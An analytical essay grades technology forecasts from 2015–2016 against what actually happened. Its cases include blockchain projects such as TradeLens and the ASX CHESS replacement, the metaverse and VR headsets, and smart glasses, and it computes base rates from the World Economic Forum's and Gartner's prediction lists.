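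At the end of 2025 all cryptocurrencies together were worth roughly $3 trillion, just under 4% of the Forum's $80 trillion figure for world GDP. Actual world GDP had grown to well over $100 trillion, so their real share was less than 3%. By late November 2026 the total had fallen to $2.08 trillion, according to CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026), or 2.6% of the Forum's figure. The forecast is a miss, but it would count as a late hit if it came true by the end of 2035. For that to happen, the market would have to roughly quadruple even if world GDP had stayed at $80 trillion.

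The respondents were still closer than someone who expected cryptocurrencies to disappear. Even measured from the Forum's overstated baseline, the market grew about 150-fold in ten years.

Market value is a generous measure of what blockchains store. It is the latest price of a coin multiplied by the number of coins, so it can rise when nobody records anything new. Bitcoin made up 58% of the November total, so a doubling of its price would have raised the "share of GDP" by 1.5 percentage points even if no more houses, contracts or shares had been recorded on a blockchain. The owners also couldn't all sell at the latest price. And the ratio isn't really a share of GDP, because GDP measures what the world produces in a year, while the value of coins is a stock of wealth.

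Market value also leaves out some of the benefits the Forum hoped for, such as better property records in poorer countries. A land register on a blockchain would be useful even though it would have no market price. But the Forum used market value for its own baseline, so it is fair to measure the result the same way.

The survey's other blockchain item was a government collecting tax through a blockchain for the first time, which 73% of respondents expected by 2025. This forecast can't be scored because its wording allows two readings. On a loose reading, it came true in late 2018, when Ohio began letting businesses pay state taxes in bitcoin through a payment company that converted the coins into dollars. On a stricter reading, Ohio doesn't count, because the Forum was describing taxes built into the ledger itself, such as a small charge on every transaction.

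### TradeLens and the rival shipping lines

IBM and the Danish shipping company Maersk launched TradeLens in 2018. Exporters, carriers, ports and customs offices had been sending each other separate messages about each container, which was cumbersome and often expensive. TradeLens let them add documents and events, such as a container's arrival at a terminal, to one permanent record, where anyone with permission could see them in real time.

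Marvin Erdly, who ran TradeLens at IBM, said that without a network of carriers, "we don't have a product" (quoted in Wright, 2022, *Maersk, IBM abandon blockchain platform*). But those carriers were Maersk's competitors. Erdly called Maersk's leading role "both a really good thing and a worrying thing" because Maersk was so large in the industry.

Many competitors joined anyway. By mid-2019 five of the six largest ocean carriers were using TradeLens, according to ABI Research, and the platform covered over half of the world's container volume. ISG Research's *Foundational Blockchain Founders as TradeLens Shuts Down* reports that the platform went on to process over 70 million containers and publish more than 36 million documents. A forecaster in 2019 who considered only whether rivals would sign up would have thought TradeLens was a success.

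In November 2022, however, Maersk (2022) announced that it and IBM would close TradeLens. Maersk said they had built a "viable platform" but that "full global industry collaboration has not been achieved," and that TradeLens could not meet its financial targets as an independent business.

Membership in TradeLens was a poor measure of cooperation. According to Wright, Maersk told the trade publication ShippingWatch that central companies had been unwilling to share the necessary data. Hapag-Lloyd, a large carrier on TradeLens, had also joined the platform's main competitor, the Global Shipping Business Network. A data architect at a Montreal container terminal complained that some firms fed their existing electronic messages into TradeLens, which made it slower than sending the messages directly.

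TradeLens also faced a legal obstacle. It offered electronic bills of lading, the legal documents that detail a shipment's goods and destination, but HFS Research's *Blockchain won’t die with TradeLens; write it off at your peril* points out that many governments did not recognise possession of a digital one. Shippers couldn't give up paper until organisations around the world accepted the new format.

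HFS Research concludes that TradeLens did not have a technology problem, which is true in the sense that the software worked. But the main reason to use a blockchain instead of a database on Maersk's own computers was to let competitors cooperate without having to trust Maersk. A shared ledger can stop Maersk from secretly changing a record, but carriers worried more about Maersk profiting from the platform and about putting their confidential data on it, and the ledger solved neither problem.

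### The Australian Securities Exchange

The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) didn't have to persuade competitors to join its blockchain project. When investors in Australia buy and sell shares, an ASX system called CHESS records who owns what and exchanges the shares for money. CHESS was about 25 years old. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project*, ASX began looking for a replacement in 2015, and in December 2017 it chose a shared ledger from the American company Digital Asset. ASX planned to switch over in April 2021, then postponed the switch to April 2023.

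On February 10, 2022, ASX told investors that its CHESS replacement project was "progressing well." The next day its regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), told a parliamentary committee that "the technology has actually been built." ASX later admitted that its own staff had been rating the project "red", meaning that it had serious unresolved problems (ASIC, *ASX admits misleading conduct relating to CHESS replacement project*, 2026). ASX halted the project in November 2022, about seven years after it had started looking for a replacement, and wrote off A$245–255 million.

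ASX's customers also lost money. The share registry Computershare had more than 60 people working on the project for over five years and spent A$15–20 million. A third of the stockbrokers' association's members answered a survey about their costs, reporting a total of A$69 million. ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026) reports a further A$20.5 million penalty against ASX for the February statement.

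Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022), which ASX had commissioned, found that Digital Asset had delivered 63% of the software for testing. Most of that covered what the system was supposed to do. Much of the work on speed, capacity and resilience remained, and it was proving difficult for several reasons:

- *Delay.* Each transaction had to travel from a customer's copy of the ledger to the main ledger and back out to all the copies. An ordinary central system doesn't need the round trip.
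- *Queues.* Suppose a broker's client sells 100 shares in a company and then another 50. Both sales change the same balance, so the system has to finish the first before it can process the second, however many computers it has.
- *Limits on batches.* Processing transactions in groups helped with volume, but it did not remove the queues, and the ledger software limited how large a group could be.

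Rising trading volume made these problems worse. Digital Asset recalled an early estimate of 2 million trades a day. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, Australians made about 7.2 million trades on the busiest day, and the new system then had to handle about 15 million a day. ASX disputes this, saying the 2 million applied only to a trial version and the original requirement for the finished system was 10 million.

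The parties also disagree about whether the ledger was to blame. Digital Asset said ASX had insisted on keeping old procedures that no modern system could carry out at that scale. One was netting, which cancels a broker's purchases against its sales so that only the difference changes hands. In Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?*, Digital Asset's chief executive, Yuval Rooz, said the technology was already working for Deutsche Börse, Goldman Sachs and Broadridge. Rooz was defending his own product, and those systems were less ambitious, but they show that a shared ledger can work in finance.

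Accenture's most damaging observation had little to do with speed. It questioned the purpose of the consensus layer, the part of the system through which the copies agree, "given ASX's position as the central market operator." In other words, ASX already decided what the official record was, so it had little need for a procedure by which many parties could agree on one. (Accenture later won the job of integrating the replacement, though by then ASX had been through its own review and reached much the same conclusion about the design.)

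In 2023 ASX chose an existing product from Tata Consultancy Services, which already supplied related products in Finland, South Africa, New Zealand and Canada. The clearing part went live on April 20, 2026, and ASX expected the settlement part in 2028 or 2029.

### Why an ordinary database usually won

A shipping company that installs an ordinary database can track its own containers better the same day, whatever its competitors do. A shared ledger offers little more than that until other companies use it too, so the first members bear the costs while they wait.

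A platform with half of an industry on it can be far less than half as useful as one with the whole industry. Suppose a complete record of a shipment needs entries from six parties: an exporter, a carrier, two terminals and two customs offices. If each has a 50% chance of being on the platform, independently of the others, only 1.6% of shipments will have a complete record (0.5⁶). At 90% each, the figure is still 53%. In practice the figures would be higher, because members tend to share the same busy routes.

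Banks had the same difficulty. Contour was a network for the bank guarantees used in international trade. According to Business Reporter's *Blockchain*, it pleased the bankers who ran it, but buyers and sellers saw no benefit and smaller banks were reluctant to join. We.trade, which IBM and 12 large European banks developed, lasted five years. By early 2023 Marco Polo had become the sixth such network to fail. Contour's chief executive, like HFS Research, insisted that the technology had worked. The researchers Lustenberger and Spychiger also blamed missing network effects, weak trust and poor coordination more than technical limits.

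This explanation only partly fits ASX. Brokers had to use whatever system ASX chose, and no broker's refusal caused the project to fail. But as with TradeLens, the design's special benefits depended on other firms. ASX accepted slower processing from the start, partly so that it could later give brokers their own copies of the ledger, which would have been a benefit only if brokers had found a use for them.

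Walmart has far more power to make its suppliers join a blockchain than Maersk had over other carriers, but it has traced few products this way. It began with Chinese pork and American mangoes on an IBM ledger in 2016, and Business Reporter puts the total at just over 25 products from five suppliers, out of more than 120,000 products in Walmart's stores. A company that can set the rules and hold everyone's data can usually do so in its own database, so it rarely needs a blockchain.

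### Exchanges, stablecoins and tokenised funds

One of Gartner's 2016 forecasts, that a blockchain-based business would be worth $10 billion by 2022, came true. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, was worth well over $50 billion when it went public in April 2021. By the end of 2022 it was worth less than $10 billion, but the forecast required only that a business reach that value by then. Gartner had explained its forecast by calling blockchain "the next revolution in transaction recording", which would free up cash and speed up business processes. Coinbase instead made its money from people trading cryptocurrencies.

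Stablecoins are closer to what the enthusiasts described. A stablecoin is a token on a blockchain that a company promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. People can send it to each other at any hour without a bank transfer. On November 27, 2026, stablecoins worth $283.6 billion were in circulation, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026). Unlike bitcoin's market value, this total can't rise just because traders expect the price to rise, so it is better evidence that people want to keep money on a blockchain.

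The growth has stopped for now. CoinLab reports that the supply fell by $20.8 billion in the first eleven months of 2026 and that the market was heading for its first annual decline since 2023. That fall implies a supply of about $304 billion at the end of 2025. The drop over the 30 days to November 12 was the steepest since May 2022.

Stablecoins spread without the agreement that TradeLens needed. Two people can use a digital dollar even if every bank ignores it, and traders on cryptocurrency exchanges had an immediate use for one. But stablecoins still rely on an intermediary, because a holder has to trust the issuing company to have the dollars. Two tokens, Tether and USD Coin, make up about 85% of the market, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar Stablecoin Supply Falls $14.86 Billion Over 30 Days* (2026).

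Tokenised funds, which are investment funds whose shares exist as tokens on a blockchain, are much smaller, and counts of them disagree. EconoTimes' *A $34.2 Billion Tokenized-Fund Market Gives Ethereum a 47.1% Share* (2026) puts their total at $34.2 billion in October. Yet the asset manager BlackRock counted only $31 billion at the end of that month for all tokenised "real-world" assets, a category that ought to include the funds (EconoTimes, *BlackRock Finds Network Growth Alone Does Not Ensure Token Value*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Global Tokenized Asset Market Reached $39.1 Billion in Early September 2026* (2026) puts all tokenised assets at $39.1 billion, about 61% of which were Treasuries, corporate loans and money market funds. That count also included some tokens that follow a company's share price without making the holder an owner.

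Even the largest of these totals is about 0.05% of the Forum's $80 trillion. Established financial firms are now putting real products on blockchains, but on a far smaller scale than the forecasters expected by 2025.

### Grading the forecasts

| Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2016: a blockchain-based business worth $10 billion by 2022 | Coinbase passed it in 2021, as a trading exchange | Hit in another form |
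| Gartner, 2017 and June 2019: $176 billion of business value by 2025 | No definition and no count | Unscorable |
| Gartner, October 2019: half of $3.1 trillion by 2025 | No definition and no count | Unscorable |
| Gartner: $3.1 trillion by 2030 | Not yet due | Unscorable without a definition |
| Gartner, June 2019: 90% of companies' blockchain platforms need replacing by 2021 | Nobody counted | Unscorable |
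| Gartner, June 2019: no single dominant platform within five years | Several stayed in use, but "dominant" has no threshold | Unscorable, probably a hit |
| 58% of Forum respondents: 10% of world GDP on blockchains by 2025 | Less than 3%, by market value | Miss |
| 73% of Forum respondents: a government collects tax through a blockchain by 2025 | Ohio accepted bitcoin through a payment company | Unscorable, a hit on the loose reading |
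| The Forum's report: financial services move to blockchains and bypass institutions | $284 billion in stablecoins, which companies issue | Unscorable, but closest to a hit in another form |

Counting stablecoins does not make the GDP forecast correct, because they equal only about 0.35% of $80 trillion and are already included in market value. They do support the Forum's broader expectation that people would exchange money directly on blockchains, though the Forum gave no size or date for that. Gartner's $10 billion forecast could count as correct, since Gartner did not specify the kind of business in the headline. The stricter grade also considers Gartner's explanation, because a client who followed it in 2016 would have invested in shared record-keeping, as Maersk and ASX did.

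## The metaverse and headsets

The metaverse, as companies promoted it in 2021 and 2022, was a set of shared three-dimensional spaces where people would work, shop and spend time with friends, usually by wearing a headset. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to show its commitment to the idea, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped it would reach a billion people within a decade. Unlike blockchain projects such as TradeLens, which needed rival companies to cooperate, the metaverse had a single rich company willing to pay for almost everything, but most people still did not want to use it.

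A virtual reality (VR) headset covers the eyes and replaces what the wearer sees. Augmented reality (AR) adds images to a view of the real world, through glasses or on a phone screen. Forecasters mostly described the metaverse in terms of headsets but included other devices in their forecasts. Citi GPS's *Metaverse and Money* (2022), from the bank Citi, called a video game on a VR headset the most popular way to experience the metaverse, but its forecast for 2030 included PCs, game consoles and smartphones. The broader definition makes a forecast easier to fulfil, but people playing games on phones aren't evidence of a shift to headsets.

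### An hour a day by 2026

Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026, 25% of people, or about 2 billion, would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse. Headsets alone could not have supported that many users. The Verge reported in early 2023 that Meta had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets, about 1% of the number needed.

However, Gartner's definition was "device independent", so tablets and phones count too. Its analyst Marty Resnick expected activities such as virtual classes and buying digital land to move eventually into "a single environment." No such environment exists, so on a strict reading nobody spends an hour a day there. A looser reading would include any lasting 3D world. One of the largest is Roblox, a collection of user-made games popular with children, which reported about 150 million daily users in the autumn of 2025. Gartner's forecast required 2 billion, more than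 thirteen times as many. Only a definition that included ordinary social media would reach that number, and under that definition the forecast would already have been true when Gartner published it.

The forecast's deadline is the end of December 2026, less than four weeks away, so it is safe to grade it a miss. If it came true by the end of 2030, it would count as a late hit.

Gartner also predicted that 30% of organisations would have products and services "ready for metaverse" by 2026. This can't be scored, because the phrase is so vague that it might cover a shop with a 3D product image on its website. Clients would have done well to ignore the forecasts and follow the advice in the same announcement, which was not to invest heavily in any particular metaverse because it was too early to know which investments would last.

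### Shopping in augmented reality

Gartner had made a more modest forecast in October 2016, that 100 million consumers would shop in augmented reality (AR) by 2020. It expected the phone game Pokémon GO to make AR familiar and retailers to then adopt it. Its example was a customer who points IKEA's catalogue app at a room and places virtual furniture in it.

The IKEA example shows that phones count. It doesn't show what counts as shopping, and the result depends on that:

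| What counts as shopping in AR | Result by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|
| Buying through AR glasses or a headset | Almost certainly a miss, because very few consumers owned a suitable device |
| Placing or trying on a product with a phone camera | Unknown, because nobody seems to have published a worldwide count |
| Using any phone camera filter | Easily a hit, because Snap reported more than 200 million people a day using AR in Snapchat |

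The bottom row is too generous because it includes selfie filters, such as dog ears, which are not shopping. The middle row fits Gartner's example best. By that measure, the forecast may well have come true, since 100 million was only about 3% of the world's smartphone owners and nobody had to buy anything to be included. But we can't score the forecast without a count of the people who took part.

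Even a clear success would be weak evidence of a platform shift, because IKEA's app ran on ordinary phones and customers who liked a virtual sofa still bought the real one from IKEA.

### Trillions of dollars by 2030

McKinsey estimated that the metaverse could generate $4–5 trillion by 2030. Citi GPS put the "total addressable market" at $8–13 trillion, with around five billion users. The ranges don't overlap, which suggests that they were measuring different things. An addressable market is the money that companies could compete for, and they may collect very little of it. McKinsey included online shopping, advertising, banking and manufacturing, so anyone checking its estimate would have to separate metaverse purchases from ordinary online ones.

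Citi's figure of five billion users has a similar problem. If the metaverse is "the next generation of the internet", as Citi GPS suggested, the figure could mean little more than that people stay online, since the International Telecommunication Union estimated that 5.3 billion people already were in 2022. If the metaverse is the immersive world described in the rest of the report, there is reason to doubt the figure, because Citi GPS itself thought that streaming such a world would probably require computing to become more than 1,000 times as efficient. Efficiency would have had to more than double every year to reach that level by 2030.

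Neither firm seems to have published a running total, so nobody can say how far along these forecasts are. A survey allows a rough comparison. McKinsey's *Value creation in the metaverse* (2022) reported that a quarter of surveyed executives expected more than 15% of corporate revenue to come from the metaverse within five years, or by late 2027. Meta (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $431 million from Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality. That was 0.7% of the company's total, and it included sales of smart glasses. Few other companies are likely to reach 15% if Meta, which named itself after the metaverse, gets less than 1% of its revenue there.

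McKinsey also counted about $120 billion of metaverse investment in 2022, of which $90–100 billion was mergers and acquisitions. Microsoft's $69 billion deal for the games company Activision Blizzard probably accounts for most of that. Buying an existing games company doesn't give people a new reason to enter a virtual world, so the total was weaker evidence of rapid progress than it seemed.

| Forecast | Evidence so far | Grade |
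|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2016: 100 million people shop in AR by 2020 | No count of shoppers | Unscorable, a hit if all camera filters count |
| Gartner, 2022: 25% of people spend an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026 | Far below 2 billion people | Miss |
| Gartner, 2022: 30% of organisations ready by 2026 | "Ready" has no definition | Unscorable |
| A quarter of McKinsey's executives: over 15% of revenue by late 2027 | 0.7% at Meta | Not yet due, probably a miss |
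| McKinsey: $4–5 trillion by 2030 | No agreed way to count | Not yet due, unscorable as worded |
| Citi GPS: $8–13 trillion and five billion users by 2030 | No agreed way to count | Not yet due, unscorable as worded |
| Zuckerberg: a billion people by 2031 | Meta is moving its virtual worlds to phones | Not yet due |

### What Meta spent and what it changed

Reality Labs lost about $88 billion from the end of 2020 to June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). It lost another $4.1 billion in the third quarter (杨, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, 2026), bringing the total to about $92 billion. Reality Labs also makes glasses, so not all of this loss came from the metaverse, and Meta doesn't publish the split.

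Meta could afford Reality Labs' losses. In the second quarter of 2026, the division spent nearly $12 for every dollar it took in, but its loss was only about a fifth of what Meta earned from Facebook, Instagram and its other apps.

Headset sales are now falling. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) reports that shipments of VR headsets fell by 37.6% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, comparing that quarter with the same one in 2025. Shipments of mixed reality headsets, which show the wearer's surroundings with virtual objects added, fell by 22.3%. Combined shipments of the two fell by about 23%. IDC's total still rose by 5.1% because it includes a fast-growing category called "extended reality", mostly glasses that work as a screen for a phone or computer. Meta's share of that total fell from 61.2% to 45.7%, which implies that it shipped over a fifth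 fewer devices.

Meta has published little about how many people use Horizon Worlds, its main virtual world. In October 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 monthly users. Meta had originally wanted 500,000 by the end of that year. Most visitors did not return after the first month.

Meta is now separating its headset business from Horizon Worlds, the virtual world that was supposed to sell headsets. Early in 2026, Meta cut hundreds of jobs at Reality Labs and put Horizon Worlds into maintenance mode, according to TechSpot. *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (Luna, 2026) describes what followed. In March, Meta decided to drop Horizon Worlds from its headsets and offer it only on phones, then said days later that older worlds could stay in VR. In September, it announced that most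 of Horizon Worlds would move to Horizon Create, a phone app for making and playing games. By November, Meta was redesigning its existing phone app around headsets and had removed the feed of virtual worlds for some users.

Meta hasn't abandoned VR. *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (Output Lag, 2026) reports that Meta's VR Glasses, which connect by cable to a pocket-sized computer, go on sale in spring 2027 for $1,299.99. Meta also expects Reality Labs to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, so it is still spending heavily. But Zuckerberg said in October that Meta would release new VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs." *Meta Is Winding Down Quest 2 & Quest Pro Support Next Year* (Luna, 2026) reported in November that support for those two older headsets would end. This is weaker evidence of retreat because the Quest 2 went on sale in 2020, and devices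 of that age often stop getting new features.

### Why money was not enough

In *Acquired*, a blog post that checks the technology predictions of 2016 against the following decade, Willems observes that VR hardware improved a great deal but "the universal consumer habit didn't follow." Money can pay for better hardware, but it helps much less with the other obstacles.

Discomfort is partly a hardware problem. A Quest 3 puts about half a kilogram on the wearer's head, and some people feel sick in VR. Meta has decided to put the computer for its next device in the wearer's pocket, which suggests that it considers weight a serious obstacle. But a lighter headset still covers the eyes, which is awkward for anyone looking after a child or drinking a coffee.

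Headsets' lack of a frequent task is probably more important. People use phones many times a day, often for less than a minute. If finding and putting on a headset takes one minute, that adds less than 2% to the time for an hour-long game but doubles the time for a one-minute task. Headsets can therefore compete for games and exercise, while messages, payments and quick purchases stay on the phone. Work meetings last long enough to justify putting on a headset, but video calls already show people's real faces.

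Virtual worlds also need other people in them. Meta could subsidise headsets and pay developers, but it couldn't make a customer's friends turn up at the same time. Suppose each of Horizon's 200,000 monthly users in 2022 visited three times a month for an hour. On average, only about 830 people would have been there at once, spread over thousands of worlds. A newcomer could easily find nobody to talk to and leave, making the place emptier for the next visitor. The Journal reported that most of the worlds had never had a visitor.

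Roblox shows that many people enjoy shared 3D spaces, at least for games. It runs on the phones, PCs and consoles they already own, so children can join their friends without a headset. This supports Meta's decision to move Horizon Worlds to phones, although Meta is entering late against strong competitors.

John Carmack, then a VR consultant to Meta, warned at the company's conference in October 2021 that setting out to build the metaverse was not the best way to end up with one. He wanted Meta to focus on products people would use right away. He gave no date or number, so his warning can't be scored, but it has held up better than the forecasts in the table.

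### Do smart glasses count?

While headset sales fell, Meta succeeded with smart glasses. Its Ray-Ban glasses weigh about 50 grams and have a camera, microphones, speakers and an AI assistant. Most models have no display. The research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than double the number a year earlier, and Meta shipped over 80% of them (Telecompaper, *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*, 2026).

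Other firms also found strong growth but disagree on how much. Tang (2026), in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, cites Counterpoint Research data showing that shipments in the first half of 2026 were more than triple those of a year earlier. Of those glasses, 96% had no display. Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, reports that shipments of glasses without displays were up 258% from a year earlier but only 22% from the second half of 2025. Most of the growth in these glasses therefore came during 2025, when shipments nearly tripled between the first and second halves of the year.

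There are other signs of a slowdown. Ubrani's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) reports IDC's estimate that smart glasses grew 167% in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) reports growth of 35.3%, with IDC counting 3.5 million units and the first decline in China, though IDC may not have counted the same products in both quarters. 观点网's *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (2026) reports a separate Chinese count, which also includes AR headsets, in which growth fell from 108% in the first quarter to 10% in the third. Glasses without a display caused the slowdown in that count, while sales of self-contained AR glasses with a display more than doubled.

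Small early sales don't rule out a platform shift. Apple sold only about 6 million first-generation iPhones. A forecaster who dismissed AI glasses because they sell in the millions would repeat Ballmer's mistake.

The glasses still don't fulfill the metaverse forecasts, even late or in another form. Half a year's shipments equal about 0.2% of the 2 billion people in Gartner's forecast. The metaverse was also supposed to move work, shopping and socializing into virtual spaces, whereas a person wearing Ray-Ban glasses stays in the real world and asks an assistant about it. The glasses have more in common with Alexa, and they better fit another old forecast, the World Economic Forum's 2015 survey item on internet-connected reading glasses. They also rely on a phone, so for now they extend the smartphone platform.

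AR glasses with a good display would be a stronger candidate, because they could show shared virtual objects and might eventually replace the phone's screen. Horne reports that shipments of AR glasses grew by 449% in a year, from a very low base. For Gartner's forecast to come true by the end of 2030, a quarter of the world would have to be spending an hour a day in shared virtual spaces, through glasses or any other device.

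## How often technology forecasts come true

A base rate has to come from complete lists of forecasts, not from famous ones. The World Economic Forum's 2015 survey and Gartner's predictions of October 2016 are two such lists, and researchers have graded several older ones. The success rates range from about 5% to almost 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what graders counted as a success.

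### The Forum's 21 tipping points

In March 2015 the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information and communications technology when they expected 21 "tipping points" to occur. The 816 respondents could choose a range of years, "it has already happened" or "never". The Forum then published the share who expected each tipping point by 2025. Those shares average 77%. If they are treated as probabilities, about 16 of the 21 should have happened by the end of 2025.

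The table grades each item by a strict and a lenient standard. For a strict hit, what happened has to match both the item's wording and the change that the Forum's report described. For a lenient hit, it only has to fit a reasonable reading of the wording, and the item gets the benefit of the doubt if nobody has counted the relevant cases.

| Tipping point | Expected by 2025 | Strict | Lenient | Situation at the end of 2025 |
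|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91.2% | Miss | Hit | Rare, unless smartwatches and wireless earbuds count |
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 91.0% | Miss | Miss | Free plans had limits, and a quarter of people were offline |
| 1 trillion sensors connected to the internet | 89.2% | Miss | Miss | Roughly 20 billion connected devices, which would need 50 sensors each |
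| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | Miss | Hit | Robots filled prescriptions, but none was a licensed pharmacist |
| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | 85.5% | Miss | Miss | Smart glasses sold only in the millions |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84.4% | Miss | Miss | About 74% of people were online |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84.1% | Miss | Hit | Czinger built a sports car around printed structural parts |
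| First government replaces its census with big data | 82.9% | Miss | Hit | Denmark and others counted people from official registers |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | Miss | Miss | None |
| 5% of consumer products printed in 3D | 81.1% | Miss | Miss | Far below 5% |
| 90% of people use smartphones | 80.7% | Miss | Miss | Roughly 60% |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 78.8% | Miss | Miss | About 74% |
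| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78.2% | Miss | Miss | A few thousand robotaxis |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | Miss | Miss | None |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | Miss | Hit | Auditors used AI tools, but people still ran and signed the audits |
| A government first collects tax through a blockchain | 73.1% | Miss | Hit | Ohio had accepted bitcoin through a payment company |
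| Over half of internet traffic to homes is for appliances and devices | 69.9% | Miss | Miss | Video took the largest share |
| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | 67.2% | Miss | Miss | Private cars were far ahead |
| First city of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | 63.7% | Miss | Hit | Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, had none |
| 10% of world GDP on blockchains | 57.9% | Miss | Miss | Less than 3%, by market value |
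| First AI on a corporate board | 45.2% | Hit | Hit | Kazakhstan's state fund Samruk-Kazyna gave an AI system a board vote in 2025 |

Of the 21 forecasts, one (5%) came true under strict grading and eight (38%) did under lenient grading, only half of the 16 that the shares implied.

Even 38% overstates the forecasts' success, because three of the lenient hits had arguably happened before the survey. Denmark stopped sending out census forms decades ago, a San Francisco hospital opened a robotic pharmacy in 2011, and Thimphu already had no traffic lights in 2015. Thimphu uses police officers to direct traffic, while the Forum listed its traffic-light prediction under smart cities, where networks of sensors manage the roads. Without these three items, the lenient rate is five out of 18, or 28%.

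Eight of the items needed only a first example, such as one printed liver. The other 13 needed widespread adoption, such as a tenth of all cars. On the lenient reading, six of the eight firsts came true, but only two of the 13 adoption items did. Respondents had been slightly more confident about adoption, at 79% on average, than about firsts, at 74%. A single company can produce a first example, but a tenth of US cars is nearly 30 million vehicles. Every platform shift requires widespread adoption, so the lower success rate is the relevant one for most of the forecasts in the earlier sections.

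Some forecasts that missed were right about the direction of change. Internet access rose from 43% of the world's population in 2015 to about 74%. At that pace it would pass 90% in the early 2030s, and the forecast would come true late. The Forum's report had expected access to reach three-quarters of the world "in only a few years", but that took ten years.

### What the Forum's percentages mean

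Treating the shares as probabilities gives a Brier score of 0.62 on the strict grades and 0.42 on the lenient ones. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that guessing 50% every time would have scored.

This may exaggerate how overconfident the respondents were, because the share who expected an event by a given date can be higher than the probability they gave it. Suppose all 816 thought driverless cars had a 60% chance of reaching the 10% mark by 2025. If each had to name one date, all of them might have chosen 2025 or earlier, and the published figure would have been 100%.

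A simpler test avoids this problem by comparing what most respondents expected with what happened. Most expected 20 of the 21 items by 2025. None of those 20 happened on the strict reading, and seven did on the lenient one. The only item that happened on the strict reading was the AI director, which most respondents did not expect by 2025.

The Forum also published an average expected date for each item. These dates are even less useful because they leave out everyone who answered "never", which was 30.5% of respondents for the AI director. The Forum considered replacing "never" with an arbitrary number, such as 50, but thought this was less sound. Counting "never" as 50 years would have moved the expected date for the AI director from 2026 to about 2038, and the date for 10% of GDP on blockchains, where 20.4% answered "never", from 2027 to about 2035. The Forum could have used the median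 date instead, since a median only requires ranking "never" after every other answer.

### Gartner's ten predictions of October 2016

Most of Gartner's ten predictions are hard to grade because, although each has a number and a year, the number refers to something that nobody counts.

| Prediction by Gartner | Grade |
|---|---|
| 100 million consumers shop in augmented reality by 2020 | Unscorable, with no count of shoppers |
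| 30% of web browsing sessions have no screen by 2020 | Unscorable, probably a miss |
| 20% of brands abandon their mobile apps by 2019 | Unscorable, probably a miss |
| Algorithms "positively alter" the behaviour of over 1 billion workers by 2020 | Unscorable, with no test of "positively" |
| A blockchain-based business is worth $10 billion by 2022 | Hit in another form |
| 20% of everything a person does involves one of seven digital giants by 2021 | Unscorable, probably a hit |
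| Every $1 spent on innovation requires another $7 to put it into practice, through 2019 | Unscorable, with no agreed way to divide the spending |
| Connected devices add less than 3% to demand for data-centre storage through 2020 | Unscorable, probably a hit |
| Connected devices save $1 trillion a year by 2022 | Unscorable, with no agreed baseline |
| 40% of employees can cut their healthcare costs by wearing a fitness tracker by 2020 | Unscorable, because "can" doesn't require anyone to do it |

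Only one of the ten forecasts can be scored, which is too few for a success rate. If the "probably" grades are right, the list contains three hits and two misses, and the other five remain uncertain. The two probable hits were also the least adventurous predictions, and neither depended on people giving up a familiar product. One predicted that Google, Apple, Amazon and four other giants would stay important, and the other that a new technology would strain data centres less than people might fear.

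### Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century." Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade the list. As Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, each expert rated every forecast on a five-point scale from "truly remarkable" to "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average rating was at least as good as the second-best grade, which meant a good prediction that had come true.

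The experts judged about 45% of the forecasts correct. They gave some of their highest ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and their lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Around 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the forecasts. They may not have expected that many to come true, since they also called their book a framework for speculation. Muehlhauser thinks they did, because they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations a chance of between one in six and five in six, which implies a better than 83% chance for each of the main 100. A forecaster who gave each of the 100 a 92.5% chance would have a Brier score of 0.47, again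 worse than giving each a 50% chance.

Albright argues that the computing forecasts succeeded because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967 and continued to do so. Forecasters could extend this trend instead of having to guess at a breakthrough.

### Growth markets, dated events and military technology

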